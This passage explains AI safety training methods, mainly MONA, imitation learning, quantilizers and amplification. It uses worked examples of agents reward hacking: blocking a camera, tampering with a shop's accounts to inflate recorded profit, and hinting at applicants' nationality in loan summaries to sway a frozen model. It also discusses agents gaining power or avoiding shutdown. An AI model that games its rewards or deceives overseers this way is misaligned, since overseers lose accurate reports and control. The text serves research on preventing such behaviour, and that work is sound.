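Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't undo. If a research assistant would otherwise work for a day before anybody judged the result, he suggests letting it work for an hour and then judging whether its approach is sensible. Finding the limit would require analysing what could go wrong and testing how reliably the overseer judges work of different lengths. Lindner concedes that the safe step might be very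 short for an AI far more capable than people, and nobody knows how short.

Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, described how this might work for an agent that uses a computer. If the agent is booking a restaurant table, an inattentive overseer might approve of clicking the menu instead of the booking link. The agent would then go back, and the overseer would be unlikely to make the same mistake twice. Shah expects such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He would also make each step much longer than one click, perhaps around a hundred simple actions.

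A designer can also keep the steps short and let training look a few steps ahead. Training then counts the immediate rewards within a horizon of $M$ steps, plus the overseer's approval at the end of the horizon. In the camera experiment, $M = 1$ gives MONA and $M = 50$ gives ordinary training.

With an intermediate horizon, rewards beyond the horizon can still affect an agent's choices. Suppose the shop agent has a two-day horizon, so it considers Tuesday's reward when choosing on Monday and Wednesday's when choosing on Tuesday. If it learns to sacrifice some profit on Tuesday to earn more on Wednesday, this changes the consequences of its choices on Monday. Wednesday's reward can therefore affect what the agent does on Monday. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably less dangerous than optimizing for Wednesday's reward directly, but they find the effects hard to predict.

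The safe horizon also depends on the hack. In one version of the camera environment, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer who doesn't know what the hacks are can't work out the safe horizon and has to guess cautiously.

### Looking further and doing worse

A longer horizon does not necessarily make an agent more capable or less safe. The paper demonstrates this for capability with an example in which the agent chooses once between two paths and then follows the chosen path for three steps. Lindner recalled the rewards below for Filan, and they add up to the totals in the paper.

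| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

With a one-step horizon, the agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path, which happens to be the best. With a two-step horizon, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, which is the worst. With a three-step horizon, it takes the upper path again.

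The same kind of luck can work against safety. The first move of a long hack may look good for unrelated reasons, and a short-sighted agent will then make it. The rest of the hack may then be close enough for the agent to find. This is why Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks, even with perfect optimization. They expect such accidents to be rare, because a long scheme that ends badly but looks good to people is hard to find without searching for it.

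Turning that expectation into a theorem would require specifying which environments are realistic. Filan suggested assuming that each reward usually resembles the previous one, which would make the jumps in the table very unlikely. Lindner preferred this to the assumptions his team had tried, but neither of them worked it out. An agent that deliberately prepares a hack may create such a jump, as the shop's agent does when a dull change to the accounts leads to a spectacular order. The assumption might therefore exclude the cases that matter most.

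### The resemblance to chatbot training

Developers commonly train chatbots by having people, or a model of people's preferences, rate single replies. Training then makes highly rated replies more likely and doesn't credit a reply with the ratings of later ones. Lindner told Filan that this is already a kind of MONA. If a whole reply counts as one step, the horizon is one step long, and the chatbot has no incentive to use one reply to get a better rating for the next.

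A person rating a reply may simply say whether they like it, whereas a MONA overseer has to judge how much a step will help with the rest of a long task. MONA can also add an immediate reward from the environment, such as the share of tests that a program passes, and can let training look a few steps ahead. MONA is meant for agents that act many times before they finish. The usual way to train such agents is to reward the final result and pass that reward back through everything the agent did.

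Chatbots also show what MONA leaves unsolved, because a trick that earns reward within a single reply, such as flattery, will survive a switch from long-horizon training to MONA. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports training conversational models on single replies and on whole conversations. In both cases, the models learned to exploit the system that scored them, partly with the same tricks, such as piling up several questions in one reply.

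### Whether to use it yet

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train the systems of 2025 with MONA, because those systems could do only limited harm and the researchers thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. An agent trained with MONA will also usually score worse on whatever the developer measures, because it isn't optimizing total reward. The researchers recommended improving monitoring first, and studying MONA before more capable systems made it necessary.

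They make an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. Such a developer might need MONA well before AI systems surpass people. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because it removes the failures that the monitor detects and leaves the ones it misses to multiply.

The advice rested partly on Shah's observation at the time that there was little serious reward hacking, let alone hacking over several steps. That has become harder to maintain. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested language-model agents on tasks that require a series of tool uses. On identical tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited flaws in the evaluation substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the additional reinforcement learning. But an exploit in a long task may need only one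 step, so this finding strengthens the case for addressing reward hacking more than the case for MONA.

In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) listed MONA among its efforts to keep AI systems' long-term planning understandable to people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, names it as a way to address deception by agents. The core team had moved on to other work by the time Shah answered readers' questions about the paper, but he and Lindner both hoped that somebody would try the method in a more realistic setting. Lindner thought this had become easier as language-model agents improved. No developer is publicly known to have trained a larger agent with MONA in 2026.

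*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the only known new test from that year, used the camera and boxes again. It first confirmed the original contrast from data that DeepMind had released. In those data, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA and accurate approval never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

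Heath then replaced the accurate approval with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to lead to the hack. The reward was the difference between the two estimates. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it did what the developers wanted only 11.9% of the time.

These results are weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The second classifier also needed examples of the hack to learn from, whereas MONA's main promise is to prevent hacks that the overseer doesn't know to look for.

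## Imitating human methods and the ceiling on what it can reach

A MONA agent can earn reward for a step its overseer would never have thought of, as long as she expects the step to help. In imitation learning, the only approved means are those a person would have used. The shop's owner records what she does in each situation, and training makes the agent more likely to do the same.

Training commonly scores the copy by its *cross-entropy*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the agent gave to the action the person actually took. Suppose that when tea runs low, the owner reorders it 70% of the time and phones the supplier 30% of the time. An agent that gives these actions the same probabilities has a loss of

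$$-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 0.3 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.61$$

which is the lowest possible. If the agent moves a tenth of its probability to sending her a flattering report, leaving 0.63 and 0.27 for the other two, the loss rises to about 0.72. It makes no difference how much she would have enjoyed the report.

### Scored by distance from the person's own answer

The safety case for imitation starts from how the agent is scored. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes models that choose an output by a fixed standard, such as its distance from a human's answer, from models that choose it for its consequences. With imitation, the overseer only works out what she would do herself, and the agent's score depends on how close it came. A manipulative answer gets no reward unless she would have given it too.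 Imitation therefore removes the incentive for flattery and other single-step tricks, while MONA leaves that incentive in place.

Imitation still needs a short horizon. Suppose an assistant's answers influence its owner's later decisions, and training also rewards the assistant for predicting those decisions. Hubinger notes that the assistant might then give simpler and less useful answers because they make the owner easier to predict.

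MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky considered exact imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's plans. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), he wrote that an exact copy of a person is exactly as trustworthy as that person, and that this isn't true of an agent trained to maximize the person's approval. Suppose developers reward an AI for writing a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can easily test whether the program solves them, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would be no more likely than the programmer to hide a transmitter in the program.

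Real copies will be inexact, and Yudkowsky did not know how quickly the protection would weaken. A copy that differed from a trusted person only in being slightly less clever would be almost as safe, but one that was only good enough to convince human judges could do anything the judges couldn't detect. He also thought that imitating someone exactly was harder than outperforming them, since it is easier to build a Go program that beats a particular master than one whose games scholars can't tell from the master's. Christiano replied that perfect imitation would solve the Rubik's Cube problem, but he didn't think perfect imitation was plausible. His own plan relied on an overseer more capable than the agent to inspect the agent's reasoning.

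Two copies can also give the same answers for different reasons. One might work out what the owner would do, while the other tries to raise profits because she does. Both get the same training score, but they may behave very differently in a situation her records don't cover.

### One step above the expert

A perfect copy repeats its demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose the owner buys strawberries on Monday and sells them on Tuesday. A small crate holds 10 punnets and a large one holds 25. At her usual price of £5 she can sell at most 12 punnets, but at £4 she could sell all 25. Out of habit, she buys the large crate and charges £5.

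| Crate | Cost | Takings at £5 | Takings at £4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | £20 | £50 | £40 |
| Large | £50 | £60 | £100 |

She makes £10, and so does an agent that imitates her. Suppose she instead trains the agent with MONA, and her approval for each crate equals the money she would get from selling it in her usual way. The small crate scores −20 + 50 = 30 and the large one scores −50 + 60 = 10. The agent buys the small crate, sells the strawberries at £5 and makes £30.

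Farquhar and colleagues prove that this kind of approval never leaves the agent worse off than the expert. Let $\pi$ be the expert's policy and $V_\pi(s)$ the return she would collect from state $s$ onwards. Theorem B.4 of the MONA paper sets the approval for an action to the expert's expected return from the state that follows:

$$r^A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[V_\pi(s')]$$

The theorem then states that $V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_\pi(s)$ in every state.

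The proof takes a few lines. A MONA agent picks the action $a^*$ with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. With this approval, the sum is the return from taking the action once and letting the expert do the rest. The expert's own action is one of the options, so the best option is at least as good:

$$V_\pi(s) \le r^I(s,a^*) + \mathbb{E}\,[V_\pi(s')]$$

The same inequality holds in the next state $s'$, so we can replace $V_\pi(s')$ on the right with the agent's next reward plus the expert's return from the state after that, without lowering the right-hand side. If we repeat this to the end of the task, only the agent's rewards remain on the right, and they add up to $V_{\text{MONA}}(s)$.

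Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA with this approval as a "1-step" improvement on the expert and imitation as a "0-step" improvement. In the strawberry example, one step is not enough to reach the best plan, which is to buy the large crate and charge £4, for a profit of £50. If the agent were given a large crate, it would cut the price to £4, because that would bring in £100 instead of £60. But it has no reason to buy one, since the approval is based on the owner selling the strawberries at £5. The plan pays only if both steps change together, and the short horizon that prevents multi-step hacks also prevents the agent from finding good plans like this one.

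The theorem also requires the approval to match what the expert would actually earn, which may differ from what she expects to earn. If she wrongly expects the large crate to bring in £90 at her usual price, it scores 40 and the agent repeats her mistake. Approval can correct a lapse that she would notice if she did the sums, but not a false belief. It still has an advantage over imitation, because people can often recognize better work than they can produce.

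### Mistakes that cancel out

Most imitators copy many people, which gives them another way past the ceiling. Suppose three advisers answer the same three questions, and each gets a different one wrong. An agent that copies a random adviser on each question averages two out of three, the same as each adviser, but one that gives the most common answer gets all three right.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied this effect in chess. They trained small language models to continue records of human games from the website Lichess. The training data included moves and results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

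The result depended on the *temperature* used to choose moves. At a temperature of 1, a model samples moves in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move. Near 0, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above everyone they had learned from, but the third did not exceed its cap.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, at least when every expert is equally likely to answer every question, a model that perfectly reproduces the mixture of its experts can't beat the best of them without a change such as sampling at a low temperature. Its expected reward is the average of theirs, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. A low temperature turns the mixture into something like a majority vote. This can help because weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder, and different players blunder in different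 ways. In the games the researchers analysed, a low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

Voting helps only if the errors differ. Moves varied less in the 1500 games than in the games of weaker players, at least in positions common enough to compare. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond any human expert.

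In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this and two related effects with invented facts about fictional people and places. When each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and guessed the rest wrongly, a model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

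Experts often share misconceptions, so the majority answer may be wrong. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because lawyers then supply most of the text about law. It can also combine facts known to different experts. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, the model may be able to say where the company's founder was born. All three effects depend on knowledge that someone who wrote the training data already had.

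### More hours and more people

An imitator could also outperform a person by working faster and running as many copies. A thousand copies of the shop's owner, each working ten times as fast as she does, would do about 27 years of her work in a day. This would help with checking ten thousand invoices, but it would help less with a problem she could never solve, however long she worked.

*Amplification* is an attempt to combine many short consultations into a better answer. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes two arrangements. People can work in sequence, each leaving notes for the next, or each person can pass parts of the question to others, who may divide those parts further and pass them on. The second arrangement, with no limit on the number of people, is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

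Hubinger's version, *imitative amplification*, is a simple form of iterated distillation and amplification, the approach that Byrnes rejects. The model first learns to imitate a person's unaided answers. It then learns to imitate the answers the person gives with its help, and this second step is repeated.

Suppose the person spends an hour on each answer and consults the model five times. The first model reproduces one hour of work. The second reproduces her hour plus five consultations, or 6 hours, and the third reproduces 1 + 5 × 6 = 31 hours. The fifth reproduces 781 hours, although she never spends more than one hour on an answer. At every stage, training scores the model only by how far its answers are from what she and her assistants would say. Hubinger hopes that all the effort to reach a goal then comes from people, whom developers can choose and instruct.

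Yudkowsky objected that good people can carry out parts of a plan that none of them understands. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic in the morning, can learn algebra by evening, and are then replaced. He asked whether enough of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. If they did so by blindly following rules, their good intentions would have no influence on how the method was used.

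Christiano agreed that a system of trustworthy parts can be untrustworthy. He argued that this happens when something in the system optimizes for the wrong result, so designers should add capability without adding such a process. He believed that people would eventually converge on good enough answers even if each had little time, and he wanted to settle the dispute with experiments on simple tasks. Similarly, according to Hubinger, success depends on people always being able to break a task they can't do into easier ones.

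### Sampling from the better human actions

A *quantilizer* combines imitation with limited outcome optimization. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The designer starts with the actions a person might take and how likely each one is, ranks them by an imperfect measure such as recorded profit, and keeps the top fraction. The agent then picks one of these actions at random, weighted by how likely the person was to take it. A 0.1-quantilizer uses the top 10%, while a 1-quantilizer uses all the actions and is therefore an ordinary imitator.

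If $D(a)$ is the probability that a person takes action $a$, a $q$-quantilizer takes it with probability

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

The actions that remain have a total human probability of $q$, so the agent divides each one's probability by $q$ to make the new probabilities add up to 1. Every other action gets a probability of 0, except for one on the boundary, which may be only partly included.

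Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the owner would leave refunds out of the accounts, and that doing so would produce the highest recorded profit.

| Method | Chance of leaving out refunds |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1 in 100 |
| Maximizing recorded profit | Certain |

The bound limits the chance of this fraud because people rarely commit it, even if nobody foresaw it. The same bound limits expected harm. If unmeasured effects can only be harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times as much expected harm as the people whose actions it samples. *When to use quantilization* adds that no other method with the same limit on each action's probability can score higher on the chosen measure, because a quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

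The guarantee weakens if unmeasured effects can also be good. Suppose a tenth of the owner's usual actions raise recorded profit but cause £100 of hidden harm each, while another tenth bring £100 of hidden benefit each. Her average hidden harm is zero because the two cancel out. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks actions by recorded profit may choose only the harmful ones and cause £100 of harm every time.

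Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. Any other strategy must take some action more often than people do and another less often. If the more frequent action has a huge hidden harm and the less frequent one has a matching benefit, the two can balance out at the rates people act but leave a net harm at the agent's rates.

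Carey also compared the methods in three simulations, and reinforcement learning agents exploited the imperfect measure in all of them. In one, the measure rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so the agent leaned forward and fell over. A 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball. Pinball was the only task in which the theory offered a useful guarantee. These results make quantilization look promising but unreliable in practice, where the agent has to learn the best human actions from a limited number of examples.

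Long tasks create a further problem. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh at each of four steps can make a particular four-step scheme 10,000 times as likely. Choosing among complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but the designer then needs to know how likely people are to follow each plan. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that it is hard to decide which human distribution to start from and what top fraction of it to keep.

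### Intuition that people can't spell out

Amplification works only if people can put their reasoning into questions and answers. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* doubts that amplification could reproduce the insights of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for finding answers without apparent working. Later mathematicians could verify most of his results step by step, but checking a result doesn't show how anyone would have thought of it.

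A reader replied that the stories exaggerate. In one of them, Ramanujan hears a puzzle about a street of numbered houses and immediately knows that the answer involves a continued fraction. The puzzle asks for a house $x$ on a street of $n$ houses such that the numbers on each side of it have the same sum. This gives $x^2 = n(n+1)/2$, which rearranges to

$$(2n+1)^2 - 8x^2 = 1$$

This is a standard kind of equation that mathematicians solve with continued fractions. The reader thought an experienced mathematician could make the connection within a minute. Ramanujan also drew on a result he had written down years earlier when he made his remark about the number 1729, apparently on the spot, in hospital.

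The reply makes these examples less mysterious but only partly answers the objection. Recognizing the equation within a minute takes years of practice, and a person consulted for an hour may not have had that practice. Direct imitation avoids some of the difficulty because a model can copy an expert's answers without anyone explaining them. But the model then needs many such answers, and people have no explanations to use when checking its work.

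### Learning that has to continue

Byrnes makes a more general objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He imagines a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error over a million steps while an imitator watches. The developers then freeze the imitator's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and let it play. Byrnes expects it to copy the learner's moves at various stages of skill, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves and discover strategies it never saw.

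The learner improves by changing its own weights. The frozen imitator, whose weights are fixed, would have to use its temporary calculations to reproduce the effects of millions of such changes. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could work out the learning algorithm and run it, but Byrnes thinks this is impractical for a real neural network. Similarly, a model may be able to imitate a person as he is today, or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the years he would spend creating a new field.

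Readers of the post disagreed about how much a model could learn by writing notes. One argued that a model can write an explanation of a new idea, then read it later and build on the idea, and that reinforcement learning could improve this skill. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then give the model a textbook on the subject. He predicts that it couldn't extend the subject, because its weights wouldn't change as it read the textbook and its notes. He acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment.

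The same discussion contains a small counterexample to the broadest version of his claim. One reader trained a network to imitate a simple algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best. Training covered 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully until step 100. But that algorithm needs little more than a count and an average for each machine, so the result is little evidence about imitating a scientist's career. Byrnes suggests a better test would be to end the training data before the original learner has finished improving and check whether the imitator surpasses the best performance it saw.

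A developer could let the imitator update its weights from its own notes and results. Byrnes accepts that this might work, but the further learning would come from the update procedure instead of imitation. This learning would need its own safety argument, because the agent would no longer be limited to what a person had demonstrated.

Developers first train recent language models to predict human text, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a kind of imitation learning, and then improve them with reinforcement learning. Such models have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. So a system that begins as an imitator can pass the human ceiling, but these models aren't evidence that imitation alone is enough, because the second stage rewards results that people had not demonstrated. When a reader mentioned an AI system's success in mathematics, Byrnes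 pointed out that the system relied on a program that checked its proofs.

Starting from human text doesn't preserve the safety case either. Developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Unlike a quantilizer's limit, a penalty on average distance can also let a rare action become much more common if its reward is high enough.

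## Whether approval brings outcome optimization back in

Unlike imitation learning, MONA requires the overseer to judge where a step will lead, because it rewards steps that she expects to have good results. Outcomes can therefore influence training again. They might do so through the evidence behind her ratings, through her forecasts, or through motives the agent develops while it learns to predict those forecasts.

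Suppose the shop's agent can prepare for the month in two ways. Profits are in thousands of pounds.

| Preparation | Recorded profit | Real profit | Owner's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: list the goods that are running low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: alter the accounting program | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

Training has a one-step horizon, so the agent learns whichever preparation gets the higher approval. If the owner uses her forecast as her approval, the agent learns A. Her forecast for B is too high, but this doesn't change what the agent learns as long as the forecast stays below 1. If she instead waits until the end of the month and uses the recorded profit as her approval, the agent learns B. The one-step horizon doesn't prevent this, because the approval for the first step already includes the later profit.

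She doesn't have to rely on the records completely for this to happen. If she gives the recorded profit a weight of $w$ and her forecast the rest, A still scores 1, while B scores

$$0.5(1-w) + 3w = 0.5 + 2.5w$$

which is more than 1 as soon as $w$ exceeds 0.2.

### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Here they are applied to the first step of the kettle scheme, in which the agent alters the accounts before ordering a thousand leaking kettles.

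1. **The owner forecasts how she would finish the job herself.** Altered accounts wouldn't help her run the shop, so the step earns nothing. This is very safe but restrictive, because the agent gets no credit for preparing anything she couldn't carry out.
2. **She forecasts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on.** She no longer needs to be able to finish the job, only to see why the step would help. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used approval of this kind.
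3. **She asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.** Traders who bet on the recorded profit might foresee the kettle order and predict a very good month. She would then reward the alteration without knowing why it pays.
4. **She finishes the job herself, in an accurate simulation or in reality, and uses the result.** She would never knowingly commit the fraud. But the altered books show a bestseller with no returns, so she orders the kettles, and the recorded profit rewards the alteration.
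5. **The agent finishes the job in a simulation.** It can now carry out the whole scheme. The only hacks this rules out are those that the simulation fails to reproduce, for example because it uses a fixed copy of the accounting program.
6. **The agent finishes the job in reality, and the owner calculates her approval from the rewards it collects.** This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

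In the prediction market, traders need a measurable result to settle their bets, so they forecast the measure, including its flaws. A hack that exploits those flaws can therefore get a favorable forecast before anybody has observed a result.

The last three methods also break an assumption behind MONA's proof about incentives. The proof assumed that later states don't affect today's approval. If the owner plays the task forward, they do, through the chain

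$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to r_T \to r^A_i$$

and the agent regains an incentive to control every state along it.

A brief look at the result seems much less risky. Shah, replying to a reader of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate consequence of each action, such as the page a click opens. This should prevent many silly mistakes, and it is compatible with the proof, which already allows approval to depend on the state directly after the action.

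### A frozen model finishes the task

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on results, using the loan applications from their earlier experiment. As before, the agent summarized each application, and nationality perfectly predicted the correct label. This time, a frozen model, which training does not change, used each summary to accept or reject the applicant. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

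The hack came back even though the agent was still trained to optimize only one step ahead. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model detected it. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the decisions changed too.

The paper illustrates this kind of hint with summaries from ordinary training. A Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent called her debts very low relative to her income and described the loan as small. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that she had very little money left over, and neither summary mentioned nationality.

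An honest summary lets the frozen model be right at most 70% of the time on average, so any hint that raises this share gets higher approval, even if the hint sometimes fails.

A frozen model offers some protection because it can't learn a private code together with the agent. But it already responds to a favourable tone, so the agent doesn't need a private code. The result suggests that this kind of approval blocks only hacks that the model finishing the task would fail to complete.

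Some developers rate steps automatically by working backwards from final results. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't use such ratings, even though the ratings look like process rewards. The distinction matters more as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents for long tasks, finds that training is moving from occasional rewards for outcomes towards credit for individual steps, which blurs the line between outcome and process supervision. Readers can tell little about the safety of a "step-level" reward unless the developer also says where the ratings came from.

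Hindsight can still be useful. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing human raters a simulation of what an AI's advice would lead to, so that flattering but bad advice would appeal to them less. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this addresses flattery, which is a single-step hack, but object that it encourages multi-step hacks. They would rather keep the ratings forward-looking and find another remedy for flattery.

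### Approval learned from earlier results

Heath began to test the list of six in 2026, using the camera and the two boxes. He tried accurate approval, approval with random errors, deliberately distorted approval, and two kinds of approval learned from examples. For one of the learned kinds, he also adjusted the predicted probabilities to match how often each result occurred. The best agent trained on learned approval used this adjustment, with 512 examples and a one-step horizon. The table compares its results with those from DeepMind's released data.

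| Training | Blocked the camera | Behaved as intended | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

The last agent averaged −0.363 on a score that rewards only the intended behaviour. An agent that wanders for all 50 moves gets −0.5, so the last agent had learned very little in its 1,536 training steps.

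The experiment also did not test the most important part of the list. Heath did not try approval that comes from finishing the task in a simulation, with either the overseer's policy or the agent's, and names both as future work. His learned approval did use past results, but the examples already distinguished the hack from the intended behaviour. If the examples had contained recorded rewards instead, the hack would have looked better than the intended behaviour.

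A human overseer could learn the same error from experience. Suppose the shop's owner rates each step before seeing its result, but remembers how earlier months turned out. The agent occasionally tries B, and each time she moves her forecast for B a tenth of the way towards the recorded profit of 3. Her forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.98, then 1.18. After three such months she prefers B to A, although she has rated every step in advance.

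The rule against looking at results may therefore have to cover both how the overseer rates the current step and how she learns. This would make it harder for her to forecast well, because people become good forecasters by comparing their forecasts with what happened. She could safely learn from results the agent could not influence, such as an outside auditor's stock count, but she would have to know which records to distrust.

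### When perfect approval equals perfect reward

Even an overseer who never sees a result has to think about results. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that this removes most of the difference between approval and reward. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, which rates action $a$ in state $s$, he constructed a reward that makes a far-sighted agent choose the same actions:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

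Each step earns its approval minus the discounted approval of the best action available next.

In the original kettle example, the owner's ratings added up to 13 for the fraud and 11 for the honest plan. Without discounting, these ratings convert to the following rewards.

| First step | Converted reward | Reward for the order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the accounts | 4 − 9 = −5 | 9 | 4 |
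| Check the shelves | 6 − 5 = 1 | 5 | 6 |

The totals now equal the ratings of the first steps, so a far-sighted agent checks the shelves, as a myopic agent would with the original ratings. Ngo concludes that any safety must come from the ratings themselves, since the same preferences can be expressed with a long horizon.

The conversion is sound, but the converted reward is not an outcome reward, because the −5 penalizes a particular step. One of Ngo's readers pointed out that rewards that depend only on results can't reproduce every approval function. Ngo also limits the equivalence to agents that can't influence their training. If an agent can inflate its future ratings, long-horizon training encourages it to look for ways to do so, while myopic training generally doesn't.

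Shah accepted the conversion but saw no reason to use it. The overseer has already worked out how much each step contributes, and with the converted reward, the agent would have to work it out again.

The MONA paper proves in Theorem B.3 that a MONA agent follows an optimal policy if its approval is *ideal*, meaning equal to the best return still available after each step.

Farquhar and colleagues present the theorem as evidence that MONA can be competitive. But the policy is optimal for the *recorded* reward, which is a problem when tampering raises that reward. In the camera example, pushing in one box returned 0.95, and blocking the camera to push in both returned 1.85. Ideal approval for that reward might be 1.86 for a first move towards the camera and 1.84 for a first move towards the hole. An agent that looks only one move ahead would then block the camera.

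The researchers avoided this by calculating approval from a different reward, one that gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. Under that reward, the hack returns 1 − 1 − 0.15 = −0.15. MONA's success therefore depended on the approver having the right aim, because an overseer with the wrong aim is safe only as long as she is bad at predicting which actions would achieve it.

### A novel judged by its first paragraph

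An overseer may also be misled by a future she only imagines, which Filan described to Lindner as being "reward hacked in our heads". In Ngo's example, an agent that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time plans a book full of pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and if her prediction is detailed enough, the imagined propaganda may persuade her.

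The supervisor could try to predict only that the book will contain propaganda, without imagining how it reads. Ngo answers that she then couldn't tell whether the propaganda is part of what would make the book sell. He also doubts that her forecasts could be good enough to train a capable agent but too vague to manipulate her. For example, to reward an agent for making a particular bolt months before it completes a rocket, she has to foresee why the rocket needs that bolt. Ngo thinks engineering generally depends more on exact details than persuasion does.

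The example is most convincing if the supervisor cares only about sales. If she wants a book she would endorse, a rough prediction of propaganda gives her enough reason to rate the paragraph low without imagining reading it.

Hubinger pointed out that the argument doesn't apply to imitation, which involves no such forecast. Ngo agreed, but didn't expect imitation to keep up with other methods.

### Small errors in approval

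Shah defends myopic training mainly by arguing that a small error in a reward can encourage a catastrophe, while a small error in approval probably won't. Money, influence and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any long-term goal, so an agent that maximizes a simple reward has reason to acquire them. An agent trained on approval has reason to do so only if its overseer thinks it should. Shah's example is an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points, which a person rating its moves wouldn't have approved of.

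Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the supervisor approves of whatever she expects to lead to more berries, then acquiring power earns approval for the same reason it would help earn reward. Shah answered that the supervisor would object once she saw what the agent was doing. According to Ngo, she could then just as well add a penalty to the reward.

If "small" means numerically small, Shah's claim fails. Suppose a task has 50 steps and errors are measured against what the owner really wants. If each reward is wrong by up to 0.01, a plan's total can be wrong by 0.5. One plan may look 0.5 too good and another 0.5 too bad, so the agent may choose a plan that is 1 point worse. If each approval is wrong by up to 0.01, the agent may choose an action that is 0.02 worse at every step, which also adds up to 1 point over the task.

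The claim is more plausible if it concerns the mistakes people typically make, such as leaving something out. If the shop's owner forgets that the agent can alter the books, an outcome reward is three times as large for B as for A. If she rates the steps herself, the same oversight makes B look pointless, so she gives it a low rating.

The experiments partly support this. In the camera world, large random errors in the approval made a short-sighted agent wander without finishing, and Heath's weakly trained agents mostly failed without hacking. In the loan experiment, where the approval came from a flawed measure, the hack returned. But the tasks were small, and none included an overseer who consistently favoured giving an agent more power.

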